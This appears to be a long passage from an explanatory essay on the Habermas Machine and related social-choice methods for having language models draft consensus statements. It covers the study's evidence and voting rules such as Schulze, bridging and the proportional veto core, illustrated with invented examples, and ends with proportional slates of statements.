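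So the content of the critiques improved the text. For the question of hypothetical agreement, this matters more than the comparison with human mediators. The opinions give the drafter people's views on votes at 16, while the critiques give it their objections to a particular proposal, which are much closer to the objections that Scanlon's test calls for. The reward model could not have supplied these objections from the first paragraphs, because the critiques would then have added little. A system that skips the second round and uses its predictions in place of people's reactions loses that information.

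Even so, group members chose the first version in roughly a third of the final choices. Revising the text to address one member's critique can make it worse for another, and the machine has to select a single statement.

### Changes of mind

Group agreement on the policy claims themselves rose by about eight percentage points over the session, and the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

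If agreement is the share of a group on the same side of the question, one person changing their mind in a group of five moves it by 20 points. An eight-point rise would result if one member joined the majority in two of every five groups and nobody moved in the rest. About one group in six became unanimous, and more than 60 per cent remained divided. This is a fairly large effect for a round of about fifteen minutes, but far from a general reconciliation.

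*habermas machine*, the LessWrong explainer, describes a separate cohort whose members read one another's opinions without mediation, and their views on the question did not converge. Learning what others thought, and why, was apparently not enough, and something in reading, ranking and criticising a joint statement moved people.

According to the same explainer, human mediators did about as well as the machine at bringing groups together, so the quality of the machine's writing does not seem to explain the effect. The format is a likelier cause, since both kinds of mediator gave members a statement presented as the whole group's view and asked what they thought of it.

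Data Phoenix adds that opinions moved towards the majority's, which could have happened in several ways. Dee might have found a reason in the statement that she had not considered, noticed that she was outnumbered and softened her answer, or grown less sure of her view without finding anything wrong with it. Habermas would count only the first as the right kind of agreement, and we cannot tell which occurred from ratings before and after. The control group is some evidence against the second explanation, since its members could also see when they were outnumbered and did not shift.

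A slant in the machine's text could also have pushed people's views in one direction, but the team looked for this and found no statistical relationship.

In surveys after the sessions, participants said more often than not that they had affected the outcome, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Many said that they had learned about the issue and about other people's views. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but objects that the study did not measure respect, trust or empathy between participants. These are commonly claimed benefits of deliberation, and members who never meet have little chance to develop them. They may not matter to someone who wants a text that a group can sign, but they could matter more than the wording to a town that has to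 live with the decision.

### The weight given to the minority

A statement that reflects the views of four group members and ignores the fifth could still get a high average rating. To find out whether the machine was producing such statements, Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings, which represent each text as a long list of numbers. These numbers can be treated as a point in space, with texts of similar meaning near one another. The researchers embedded the opinions and the group statements in the same space and worked out how much the majority's and the minority's opinions each contributed to a group statement's position.

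In a simplified version with one dimension, the majority's opinions sit at 0 on a line and the minority's at 1. A statement at 0 gives the minority no weight, and one at 0.5 weights both groups equally. In the real analysis, the minority's weight averaged 0.29 for the first statements and 0.36 for those revised after the critiques.

The meaning of these figures depends on how large the minorities were. In a group of five, a minority is either one member (0.2 of the group) or two (0.4). If slightly more than half of the divided groups split four to one and the rest three to two, a minority weight of 0.29 would be exactly proportional. The 2026 paper reports that the first statements weighted the two sides roughly in proportion to their size, and that the revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional weight.

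The increase probably occurs because people who disagree with a statement have more to say against it. Amir might write that the text looks fine, while Dee might write three sentences on why it takes the change for granted, which gives the drafter more material from her. The critique stage thus works somewhat like a right of reply for the losing side, though nobody designed it to favour them.

The analysis rules out the worst case, in which the machine writes up the majority's view and drops everything else. It cannot show that the minority accepted the result. Embeddings capture what a text is about more reliably than which side it takes. Suppose a statement reads: "Some of us worry that 16-year-olds would copy their parents, but we are confident that they can decide for themselves." An embedding model may well place this close to Colin's paragraph, because it is about the same worry in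 nearly the same words, even though the group has considered his view and rejected it.

Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect for a related reason. Common ground often involves a new framing that no member had offered, and such a statement may differ greatly from everyone's opinion and still please them all. A low weight for the minority would then be misleading in the other direction.

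The analysis also has to divide people into a majority and a minority on each question, and some people don't fit neatly into either. Beth is in favour of votes at 16, but only if schools teach politics properly first, so she may have more in common with Ewan than with Amir. If the statement drops her condition, she loses what she cared about, but the figures still count her as part of the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a study of how well language models summarise large sets of opinions, asked people to classify themselves. It collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked the writers whether they saw themselves as holding a minority view. It then compared how well the models' summaries represented those who said yes and those who said no. It also tried identifying unusual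 opinions automatically, as outliers in the embedding space. Self-description would identify someone like Beth, though people can be wrong about how common their views are.

The averages also don't show how the minority fared in any single group. With a mean weight of 0.36, some statements could give the minority half the text while others barely mention it. Weight in the text is also the wrong quantity for a standard like Scanlon's, under which the strength of a person's objection counts for more than the space it gets. On a proportional view, a member with a serious objection and a member with a mild dislike would each deserve a fifth of the text in a group of five.

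### How far the findings reach

All these results come from groups of about five. Groups were kept small partly because Chinchilla, in 2022, could take in only a handful of opinions at a time. The amount of text that leading models can handle grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, which largely removed this obstacle. But Tessler and colleagues warn that the same procedure, applied to a large group and tuned for endorsement, might produce short, bland statements. They also point out that a text meant to combine a thousand opinions is hard to check, and that the model might have invented some of them.

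All participants lived in the United Kingdom, and the 2,110 whose data trained the machine came from a crowdsourcing website where people over 65 were underrepresented. The machine performed equally well in a virtual citizens' assembly, which the team recruited to match the British population. That result is reassuring about age and region within one country, but less so about people who write in non-standard English or another language, whose preferences language models may predict less accurately. If the reward model mispredicts one group member's preferences more often than the others', that person's ballot in the simulated election counts for less, and the final rating will reflect this only if the effect is large enough for them to notice.

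The researchers also vetted the questions in the 2024 study, which were about British public policy. The questions were contentious, but not so divisive that people would refuse to discuss them together. Most had the form "Should we…?", which gives members a definite proposal to support or oppose. We can't tell from the results how the machine would do on a dispute about religious law, or on an open question about how an AI assistant should behave.

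The team has published its questions and data, and other researchers have begun to use them for other purposes. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares methods for choosing which participants' comments to display. It uses data from Remesh, a platform that fills in missing votes by statistical inference, and then uses the virtual assembly's data to check that the inferred votes had not produced its results. The assembly suited this check because its roughly 200 members had voted on every opinion in their own group. The findings held there too, which confirms the paper's conclusions about selecting comments but provides no new evidence about the Habermas Machine. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) also draws on the assembly's records, which cover nine questions that the team chose from about 5,500 based on participants'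 ratings of importance.

Neither paper repeats the comparison with human mediators or the measurement of changed opinions. The virtual assembly replicated the main findings, but the same team ran it with the same machine. Reanalysing public data can catch mistakes in the calculations, but only another team running new groups could show whether the effects depend on how this team recruited people and ran its sessions.

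The closest thing to a test under other conditions used a different task. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, groups of three chatted by text and divided a donation budget among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake across two studies. One study, with 204 people, compared three leading language models as facilitators. The other, with 675, compared several styles of facilitation with no facilitation. The facilitators did not significantly improve the main group measure in either study. These findings do not contradict the 2024 results, because joining a live conversation is a different job from drafting a text between private rounds. But they make it harder to credit those results to language models in general, since the private writing, ranking and critiques may account for much of the effect.

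## Rules for choosing one statement

The simulated election raised the Habermas Machine's ratings more than any other part of the system, and it needs a rule to turn votes into a winner. The machine applies the Schulze method to rankings, whereas its 2022 forerunner applied a welfare formula to predicted ratings. Tessler and colleagues see this step as a transparent way for designers to adjust the system, for example to amplify the voices of a minority. But reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same votes, so calling a statement the one a group "most agrees with" is not very informative without naming the rule.

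Suppose the five fictional participants in the voting-age session have three drafts to choose from. Statement A proposes votes at 16 in local elections once schools teach politics. Statement B proposes only that schools prepare young people better for voting. Statement C proposes a short trial in a few towns, with no commitment to anything afterwards. These are their (invented) ratings on the seven-point scale:

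| Member | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amir | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Beth | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Ewan | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Colin | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Dee | 2 | 5 | 4 |

### Rules that combine ratings

The average-rating rule picks the statement with the highest mean. C wins with 5.6. A and B tie at 5.0, even though A splits the group and B doesn't.

The maximin rule picks the statement whose lowest rating is highest. The lowest ratings are 2 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so B wins. Even if the other four people all raised their ratings of C to 7, B would still win because Dee gave C a 4. A group of five might want a consensus to work that way. In a group of a thousand, though, somebody will dislike almost any statement with content, and maximin would let that person's rating decide the result.

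Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the ratings. The products are 1,372 for A, 3,125 for B and 5,184 for C, so C wins again. (The fifth root of each product is the geometric mean, which is the α = 1 case of the 2022 formula.) A low rating reduces the product more than it reduces the average. If Colin's rating of C fell from 6 to 2, its average would drop from 5.6 to 4.8, but its product would shrink by two-thirds. The rule also handles harsh markers well. If Dee halved all her ratings, every product would halve and the order would stay the same. But on a scale from 0 to 6, a single 0 would make a statement's product 0, however highly everyone else rated it.

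### The Schulze method

The Schulze method uses only rankings. For each pair of statements, it counts how many people prefer each one, and the difference is the winner's margin. Amir, Beth and Ewan prefer A to both others, while Colin and Dee rank it last, so A wins both its contests by 3 to 2. A statement that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and the Schulze method always chooses it if there is one. A therefore wins, although two of the five people disagree with it.

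Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose nine people vote on X, Y and Z. Seven prefer X to Y, six prefer Y to Z, and five prefer Z to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, explains how the method breaks such cycles by comparing chains of victories, where a chain is only as strong as its smallest margin. X beats Y by 5 and Y beats Z by 3, so the chain from X to Z has strength 3. The only chain from Z to X is a direct win by 1, so X ranks ahead of Z. X also ranks ahead of Y by the same comparison, so it wins.

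Chooi, Gölz and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that this may be the wrong rule for finding common ground, because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority. The Habermas Machine's statements did give minority opinions some weight on average across experiments, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every group.

### Bridging

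Bridging-based ranking favours statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. The Polis software fills in the missing votes on participants' comments, places participants on a two-dimensional map where people who vote alike sit close together, and divides the map into groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for scoring a comment. For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of people who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, then divides the first sum by the second. It multiplies the results for all the groups. Because of these additions, a comment scores one half in a group that hasn't voted on it yet.

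Suppose the software puts Amir, Beth and Ewan in one group and Colin and Dee in another, and that ratings of 5 or more count as agreement. Dee's neutral 4 counts as a vote but not as agreement. B scores 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.60, C scores 4/5 × 2/4 = 0.40, and A scores 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.20. B wins because everyone agrees with it. Nobody is keen on it, but the votes don't record how strongly people agree.

The platform Remesh scores a comment by its lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product of the rates. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules using groups that make up 70 and 30 per cent of a population. Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of a comment. If 60 per cent of each group approves, Remesh scores the comment 0.60 and Polis (without the added numbers) scores it 0.36. If the supporters are instead 30 people from each group, the Remesh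 score falls to 0.43 and the Polis score rises to 0.43. For a given number of supporters, the Remesh score is highest when the groups approve at equal rates. The Polis score increases with the number of pairs of supporters who come from different groups, which is 756 in the first case and 900 in the second.

Both platforms rely on a single division into groups, and the Computational Democracy Project itself warns that scores can vary a lot with the grouping. If Polis divides a town into left and right, with equal numbers of tenants and homeowners on each side, a comment that every homeowner supports and every tenant opposes gets 50 per cent approval on both sides. A comment supported by half the tenants and half the homeowners on each side gets the same score, although it does not split the town by housing.

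Blair and colleagues propose scoring a comment by using every other comment, one at a time, to split participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. They look at how the scored comment does in both groups, then average over all the splits. In one version, a comment's score depends on how much its supporters disagree with each other on other comments. Statement A would score zero, because its supporters, Amir, Beth and Ewan, approve of exactly the same statements. On votes from French presidential elections and on Polis data, the new measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method, which is useful because most participants vote on only a few comments.

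### The proportional veto core

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed protecting minorities through veto power instead of scoring. The larger a coalition of voters is, the more statements it can block. For example, 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set contains more than 70 per cent of all the alternatives. The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

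A language model can write endlessly many statements, so Chooi and colleagues weight statements by how often a given drafter would produce them. In their version, a coalition T blocks a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here μ(S) is the share of the drafter's output that falls in S, |T| is the number of people in the coalition, and n is the size of the population. A larger ε makes blocking harder, so more statements can be in the core. Some allowance like this is needed because the core for ε = 0 can be empty. This happens if everyone always prefers a statement that the drafter writes a little more rarely, since the whole population can then block any statement.

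Suppose each of the three statements in the example has a weight of one third and ε is 0. Colin and Dee make up 0.4 of the group, so to block a statement they need a set of statements they both prefer to it, with a total weight above 0.6. They both prefer B and C to A, and those two weigh 0.67, so they block A. Amir, Beth and Ewan need a weight above 0.4. They prefer A and C to B, so they block B. They also prefer A to C, but A alone weighs only 0.33. Dee prefers B to C, but on her own she would need a weight above 0.8. Nobody can block C, so only C is in the core.

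A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which it enters the core, and Chooi and colleagues use it to measure how far a statement falls short of common ground. C has a critical ε of 0, A has 0.07 and B has 0.27. B does worst even though it won under maximin and bridging and all five people agree with it. The veto core depends only on rankings, and three people rank B last. A coalition can therefore block a text that its members would sign, because they prefer most of the alternatives. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a statement that nobody finds unacceptable.

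The weights matter just as much. If the drafter writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, B and C together weigh only 0.5, so Colin and Dee can no longer block A. The other three can now block C, because A alone weighs more than 0.4. The core now contains only A, although the five people's opinions are the same and only the frequency with which the drafter writes each statement has changed. Chooi and colleagues accept that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and somebody has to choose it.

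*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) describes a wider family of cores, in which the weights can also come from the votes. One version weights each candidate by how many voters place it in their top k. A small k favours the majority and a large k protects minorities. In the example, k = 1 gives A three-fifths of the weight and makes it the only candidate in the core. With k = 2 or k = 3, only C is in the core.

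Protecting minorities can produce a winner that is farther from voters overall. Economists and computer scientists often picture voters and candidates as points in space, with each voter preferring nearer candidates. They then compare the voters' total distance from the winner with their total distance from the best candidate. The ratio is at most 3 for any candidate in the core with k = 1, and no rule without randomness can guarantee a lower one. For Moulin's core it can reach 2m − 1, where m is the number of candidates, or 31 with sixteen drafts. These are worst cases, and the ratio may be far lower for ordinary groups.

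### Finding a statement in the core

Nobody can check every statement a model might write, so Chooi and colleagues use samples. Their algorithm has the drafter write a large batch of statements. It then picks a person at random and deletes the statement she likes least, repeating this with other random people until one statement is left. With high probability, that statement is in the core for the chosen ε.

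The number of statements and the number of questions both grow roughly as 1/ε², with an extra logarithmic factor, and neither depends on the size of the population. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If half the population prefers X to Y and the other half prefers Y to X, which statement belongs in the core depends on which one the drafter writes more often. When the drafter writes one only slightly more often than the other, finding out which is like finding out which way a slightly biased coin leans.

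Producing a good statement takes far fewer drafts than identifying one. For ε = 0.1, thirty drafts have at least a 95 per cent chance of including a statement in the core. The Habermas Machine's sixteen drafts give the same chance for an ε of about 0.17. But identifying such a statement with 95 per cent confidence takes roughly 10,800 drafts under the algorithm's formula, and nobody will read thousands of texts to name the worst. Chooi and colleagues show how to replace each question with a series of easier comparisons between two statements, but this many drafts would require about 58 million comparisons. In practice a reward model would have to give the answers, and the guarantee would then cover its predictions instead of people's actual preferences.

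With few statements, the random choice of people strongly affects which statement wins. If the algorithm starts with one copy each of A, B and C, it ends with C only 56 per cent of the time, with A 36 per cent and with B 8 per cent. Veto by consumption avoids this randomness. Everyone wears down their least favourite remaining statement at the same speed, and the last one left wins. In the example, B is eliminated first, then A, so C wins.

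### How the usual rules did

Chooi and colleagues tested the rules on simulated people. For each of six political topics, they took 100 fictional adults from a set of detailed personas and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, write a statement for each person and rank all 100 statements on that person's behalf. They gave each rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated the critical ε of its choice for the full 100.

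| Method | Mean critical ε, abortion | Mean critical ε, policing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0015 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0268 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0103 |

Plurality, which elects the statement with the most first places, did worse than a random choice on all six topics. A statement can get the most first places from a small group of voters while large groups rank it near the bottom. The Borda count, which gives a statement one point each time a voter ranks another statement below it, came second on every topic.

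Veto by consumption was bound to do well because it looks for exactly what the researchers measured. Schulze's average critical ε on abortion was more than ten times higher, but that still means ignoring only about one voter in a hundred. Chooi and colleagues found that Schulze can pick statements with a large critical ε, so individual groups may fare much worse than the average. The rules ranked in the same order on real election data. For policy statements, though, one language model, playing different people, cast all the votes, and real disagreement may be sharper or messier.

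They also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement. Given only the topic, it did about as well on abortion as Schulze had, with a critical ε of 0.0103. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, the figure rose to 0.2775, worse than a random choice. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered it to 0.1065, while veto by consumption stayed at 0.0013. The middle position a model writes seems to depend on a default public, and it can be a poor fit for a group that differs from that public.

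### Should copies count?

Drafters produce near-copies of the same statement, which can distort a vote. In the example, A and C tie under the Borda count with 6 points each. If the drafter adds a near-copy of A that everyone ranks just below the original, A wins by 11 points to 8. If it adds a near-copy of B instead, C beats A by 10 to 9. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for this problem, called independence of clones. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Removing one of them should not change the result, except that if the removed clone was the winner, the other may win instead. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts the test to the training of AI systems on human preferences. The Habermas Machine's designers chose the Schulze method because it passes the test.

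Chooi and colleagues think clone-proofness is the wrong aim. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and a text insulting a minority 1 per cent of the time, and a sample of 100 texts matches those rates. If voters consider the summaries interchangeable, a clone-proof majority rule counts them as one candidate, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, the summaries keep their 99 per cent weight, so any minority larger than 1 per cent of the population can block the insult.

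The example is a strong argument against pure majority rule, but it is less clear that copies of a statement should add to its weight. The summaries' frequency helps the minority only because the drafter usually writes decent ones. If the drafter favoured one side, the same weighting would protect that side's texts, as it protected A once A made up half the output. To reduce this risk, Chooi and colleagues suggest using a politically moderate model, or drawing voters at random and having the model write a statement from each one's point of view. The second method ties the weights to the population if the model imitates people accurately.

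Clone-proofness may also protect less than it seems to. Drafts are rarely exact clones, because two statements stop being clones as soon as one voter ranks another between them. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates the Schulze method can fail however close two candidates come to being clones. In one example with 1,300 voters, all but 13 rank two candidates side by side and one of the two wins, but removing either makes a third or fourth candidate win. This cannot happen when there is a Condorcet winner, because then at least one of the pair can be removed without changing the result. Delemazure also examined real votes, including Scottish elections, figure-skating results and 2,581 rankings by groups of five from the Habermas Machine study. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one of them changed the winner, especially under rules that pass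 Tideman's test. The test therefore still seems a useful guide to how a rule behaves.

### Fairness while the text is being written

All these rules choose among finished texts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this gives the language model a new kind of agenda control, and they apply fairness to each step of the writing instead. They represent each member by a copy of a language model that has been given her opinion. At each step, every copy assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a member's copy assigns a very low probability to a text, she would be unlikely to write it.

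To produce a single statement, they apply maximin to these probabilities. They add up the logarithms of a text's token probabilities for each member and look for the text whose lowest total is highest. They can't check every possible text, so one of their methods, beam search, keeps the four most promising beginnings, extends each, and again keeps the best four. Another looks several tokens ahead before choosing the next one, because otherwise the search might avoid a phrase that one member dislikes at first but would accept once a qualification followed it.

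They also offer a version that draws a statement at random, with odds set to maximise Nash welfare. Suppose three members want only text X and two want only text Y. The Nash-optimal lottery picks X 60 per cent of the time and Y 40 per cent. No coalition can then do better with its proportional share of the probability. This guarantee is proven, but it applies before the draw. Afterwards, either two or three of the five members have a statement they never wanted, which few people would call a consensus.

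Blair and Larson compared their single-statement methods with others on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They measured perplexity for the member whose copy gave the text the lowest probability, with lower figures meaning a better fit. Beam search averaged 2.87, the best of four ordinary drafts 6.35, a Habermas Machine built by prompting a modern model 9.67, and the original machine's statements 15.69. The comparison heavily favours beam search because it optimised the quantity being measured, using the same small model that measured it, while a different model had written the original machine's statements. No people rated the results.

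The method depends on whether a text's probability tracks agreement. Blair and Larson checked this with 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements. The probabilities matched the ratings better as the model saw more of each person's opinion, but the match remained fairly weak even with the whole text. More fundamentally, people often agree with things they would never have written. All five copies might assign a low probability to a new framing that all five members would welcome, and the search would then miss it. Blair and Larson have no guarantee for single statements and suggest treating the output as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision.

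## Slates of statements with proportional representation

A slate gives each large group with a shared view its own statement, much as a parliament gives seats to several parties. Computer scientists had already treated the choice of representative comments on Polis and Remesh as a committee election, with statements as candidates and people voting for those they agree with. Fish and colleagues extended this approach to statements nobody has submitted, so the candidates are all the statements anyone could write on the topic, and a language model has to search among them.

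### Proofs first, tests second

Nobody can prove theorems about what a language model will write, so Fish and colleagues split the problem in two. They first assume an oracle that answers discriminative and generative queries perfectly, and prove what an algorithm can guarantee using it. They then implement each type of query with calls to a real model and measure how good the answers are.

The query DISC(i, α) returns person i's rating of statement α. GEN(S, r) takes a group S and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. If r equals the size of the group, the r-th highest rating is the lowest one, so GEN looks for a statement that nobody in the group dislikes much. If r is 1, the statement only has to please one person.

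Fish and colleagues call their theorems future-proof because the proofs will stay the same as better models come closer to the perfect oracle they assume. But we can conclude little from them about a slate written with imperfect answers, unless someone works out how fast the guarantee weakens as errors grow.

### Balanced justified representation

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Suppose n people need a slate W of k statements, and uᵢ(α) is person i's rating of statement α. The slate satisfies the condition if there is a way to match each person i to one statement ω(i) on it, with ⌊n/k⌋ or ⌈n/k⌉ people per statement, such that no group S, statement α and rating level θ meet all three of these conditions:

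- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to have a claim to representation. If 20 people would all rate some statement 5 or higher, but the slate assigns each of them a statement they rate below 5, the slate is not proportionally representative. The statement they would prefer can be any text, including text nobody has written yet.

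The condition is weaker than it may sound. A group of 20 has no complaint if the slate suits one member well and the other 19 badly, because 19 people are too few to make a claim on their own. For any rival statement and any rating level, the slate can leave up to 19 people below that level even if they would all rate the rival at or above it.

The balanced matching also keeps a slate from misrepresenting how many people hold each view. Suppose nine people hold one view and a tenth holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each view gives all ten a statement they like, but a reader would think that opinion was evenly divided. The older condition, plain justified representation, allows this. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* adds that on a slate of seven, two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the older condition, leaving the other five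 places unconstrained. Under the balanced version, a slate of ten would have to give the majority's view nine places. The drawback is repetition, since several places may go to nearly identical opinions.

A simpler rule would let a group object whenever all its members prefer some other statement to the ones they have. Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate can satisfy this rule. In their example, two separate trios share a slate of three statements, so one trio gets at most one statement that its members value. Preferences within the trio are cyclic, so each statement fully satisfies one member, half-satisfies another and gives the third nothing. Whichever statement the trio gets, the half-satisfied member and the one with nothing would both prefer another. The common level θ blocks this objection because the half-satisfied member already rates the current statement as highly as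 the other member would rate the new one.

### The greedy algorithm

Fish and colleagues build the slate one statement at a time:

1. Ask GEN for the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible, and add it to the slate.
2. Use DISC to find the n/k remaining people who rate it highest. Match them to the statement and remove them.
3. Repeat with the people who are left until the slate has k statements.

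If n/k is not a whole number, some rounds remove one more person than others. The algorithm is called greedy because it takes the best step available in each round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

To prove that the algorithm works, suppose a group S of at least n/k people had a valid complaint, meaning that they all rate some statement α at θ or higher but the algorithm matched each of them to a statement they rate below θ. At the start of the round in which the algorithm removed the first member of S, all of S remained, so at least n/k of the remaining people rated α at θ or higher. GEN must therefore have returned a statement that at least n/k of them rate at θ or higher. The algorithm removed exactly the n/k people who liked that statement most, so everyone it removed was matched to a statement they rate at θ or higher. That includes the first member of S, so the complaint was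 not valid.

To illustrate the steps, suppose six people rate how well each of three statements captures their viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), the scale used in the pilot surveys on abortion. Statement P is that the voting age should stay at 18, Q is that it should fall to 16, and R is that schools should teach politics better whatever the voting age. For simplicity, these are the only possible statements.

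| Person | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.33 | 4.00 |

For a slate of two, n/k is 3, so the algorithm compares the statements' third-highest ratings, which are 6 for P, 5 for Q and 4 for R. It picks P and removes persons 1, 2 and 3. Among the other three people, the third-highest rating is 1 for P, 5 for Q and 4 for R, so it picks Q. Everyone now has a statement that they rate 5 or 6, although the slate leaves out R, which has the highest average rating of the three.

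No other pair of these statements satisfies balanced justified representation. If the slate were P and R, for example, persons 4, 5 and 6 would each be matched to a statement they rate 4 or lower, though all three rate Q at 5 or higher. The slate of P and Q would still satisfy the condition if there were more statements to choose from, because only person 4 has a match rated below 6, and one person is too few to object.

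A larger slate can serve some people worse. With three places, the algorithm groups people in pairs. It assigns P to two of the first three people and Q to persons 5 and 6, which leaves person 4 paired with the remaining one of the first three. Those two disagree about P and Q, so they get R, which they both rate 4. The condition still holds because there is no statement that both would rate above 4.

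### How many people must the drafter read?

A generative query must include information about everyone in the group, but a language model can only read a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that, for 100 people and five statements, no algorithm can guarantee representation if each generative query covers at most 16 people, however many queries it makes. The proof uses an example with a few popular statements among many narrow ones. For any 16 people, there is a narrow statement that they all like as much as any popular one, so the oracle may return only narrow statements.

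Even queries that cover an eighth of the population may not be enough, because the number of queries needed can grow exponentially. For 6,000 people and a slate of five statements, the lower bound is above 10⁴³ queries.

These cases are contrived, as Fish and colleagues say, and real opinions have more structure. Fish and colleagues measure that structure with the VC dimension, a concept from machine learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest group of people in which, for every possible subset, some statement appeals above a certain level to exactly the people in that subset. If people and statements are points in a space with three political dimensions, and people prefer nearer statements, the VC dimension is only 4. When the VC dimension is finite, the algorithm can work with random samples whose size does not depend on the population, so a national consultation would not need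 longer queries than a town's.

The samples may still be large, because their size grows with the fourth power of the slate's length. For five statements, a VC dimension of 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people times a constant. The pilots avoided this problem by surveying only 100 people and summarising their answers so that they all fitted into one query.

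### What happened with a real model

In the latest version of their study, Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which predicted people's ratings with an average error of 0.93 on the seven-level scale. It handled the generative query less well. It could write a statement for a group of like-minded people, but it struggled to find such a group, and its statements barely changed when the researchers changed r. They therefore used clustering software to pick groups with similar views, had the model write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

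To test how well GPT-4o drafted statements, the researchers formed 1,000 random groups of four participants and compared its statements with the participants' own. They scored each statement by the lowest rating that any group member was predicted to give it. A single generated statement beat all four participants' statements 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The best of four generated statements did so 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. GPT-4o also predicted the ratings, so the test shows that its statements suited its own estimates of what each participant would favour.

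The first full pilot, in November 2023, was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. OpenAI funded it through its grant programme for democratic input to AI. Fish and colleagues recruited 100 US residents, balanced by age, gender and race. Participants read some background, considered three scenarios and answered four questions in writing. The algorithm, then using GPT-4, turned the answers into five statements, each with a most important rule for personalisation, a reason for it and an example.

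The researchers then showed the five statements to 100 new people, who rated how well each captured their opinion. They matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest total rating. Of the 100, 75 said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly", so 93 counted as represented.

Four of the five statements were about privacy or users' control over their data, and the other was about truthfulness. The repetition surprised the researchers, who checked the original answers by hand and found that 72 of the first 100 people had raised privacy or control unprompted. That makes four places out of five plausible. But 48 had raised truthfulness, and many had raised both, so a count of topics cannot determine how many places each deserved.

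The figure of 93 is less impressive than it looks, because a person counts as represented if one statement out of five suits her, and the researchers matched people to statements after seeing the ratings. Few people would object to a chatbot that protects their data, so a slate written without reading anyone's answers might also have scored well. The pilot did not include such a slate for comparison.

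A second pilot, on abortion, took place in August 2024 and did include a comparison. Fish and colleagues reported it in place of the chatbot study in the latest version of their paper. They again surveyed 100 US residents and then 100 others, now balanced by gender and by vote in the 2020 presidential election. In the second group, 84 people said that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked it to write five statements directly. For that slate, the comparable figure was 78.

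So most of the success came from having a capable model write five statements, and the algorithm added six people. The difference was clearer when the researchers searched for violations, checking whether 20 people who were worse served by one slate could unite behind a statement from the other. The largest group with a shared alternative had nine people against the baseline and five against the algorithm's slate. Those five wanted abortion to be a crime in all cases. They had reason to complain about how the slate represented them, but proportional representation with five statements doesn't guarantee one to a group smaller than 20.

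The search covered only statements from the two slates, so it could not prove that either one satisfies the condition. For serious uses, Fish and colleagues propose that participants also vote on the finished slate alongside statements they had written themselves. Organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation. This would protect people against a biased or manipulated model, at least where some participant had written down the view the model missed.

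### PROSE: word budgets and imperfect answers

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the slate's total length. A group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the population. If 80 people have a limit of 160 words, each person controls two words, so ten people can claim a 20-word statement.

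The algorithm starts at the highest rating level and looks for a short statement with enough supporters at that level to justify its length. If it finds one, it adds the statement to the slate and removes as many supporters as that length requires. Otherwise it tries longer statements, then lower rating levels. Nobody has to decide in advance how many camps opinion falls into.

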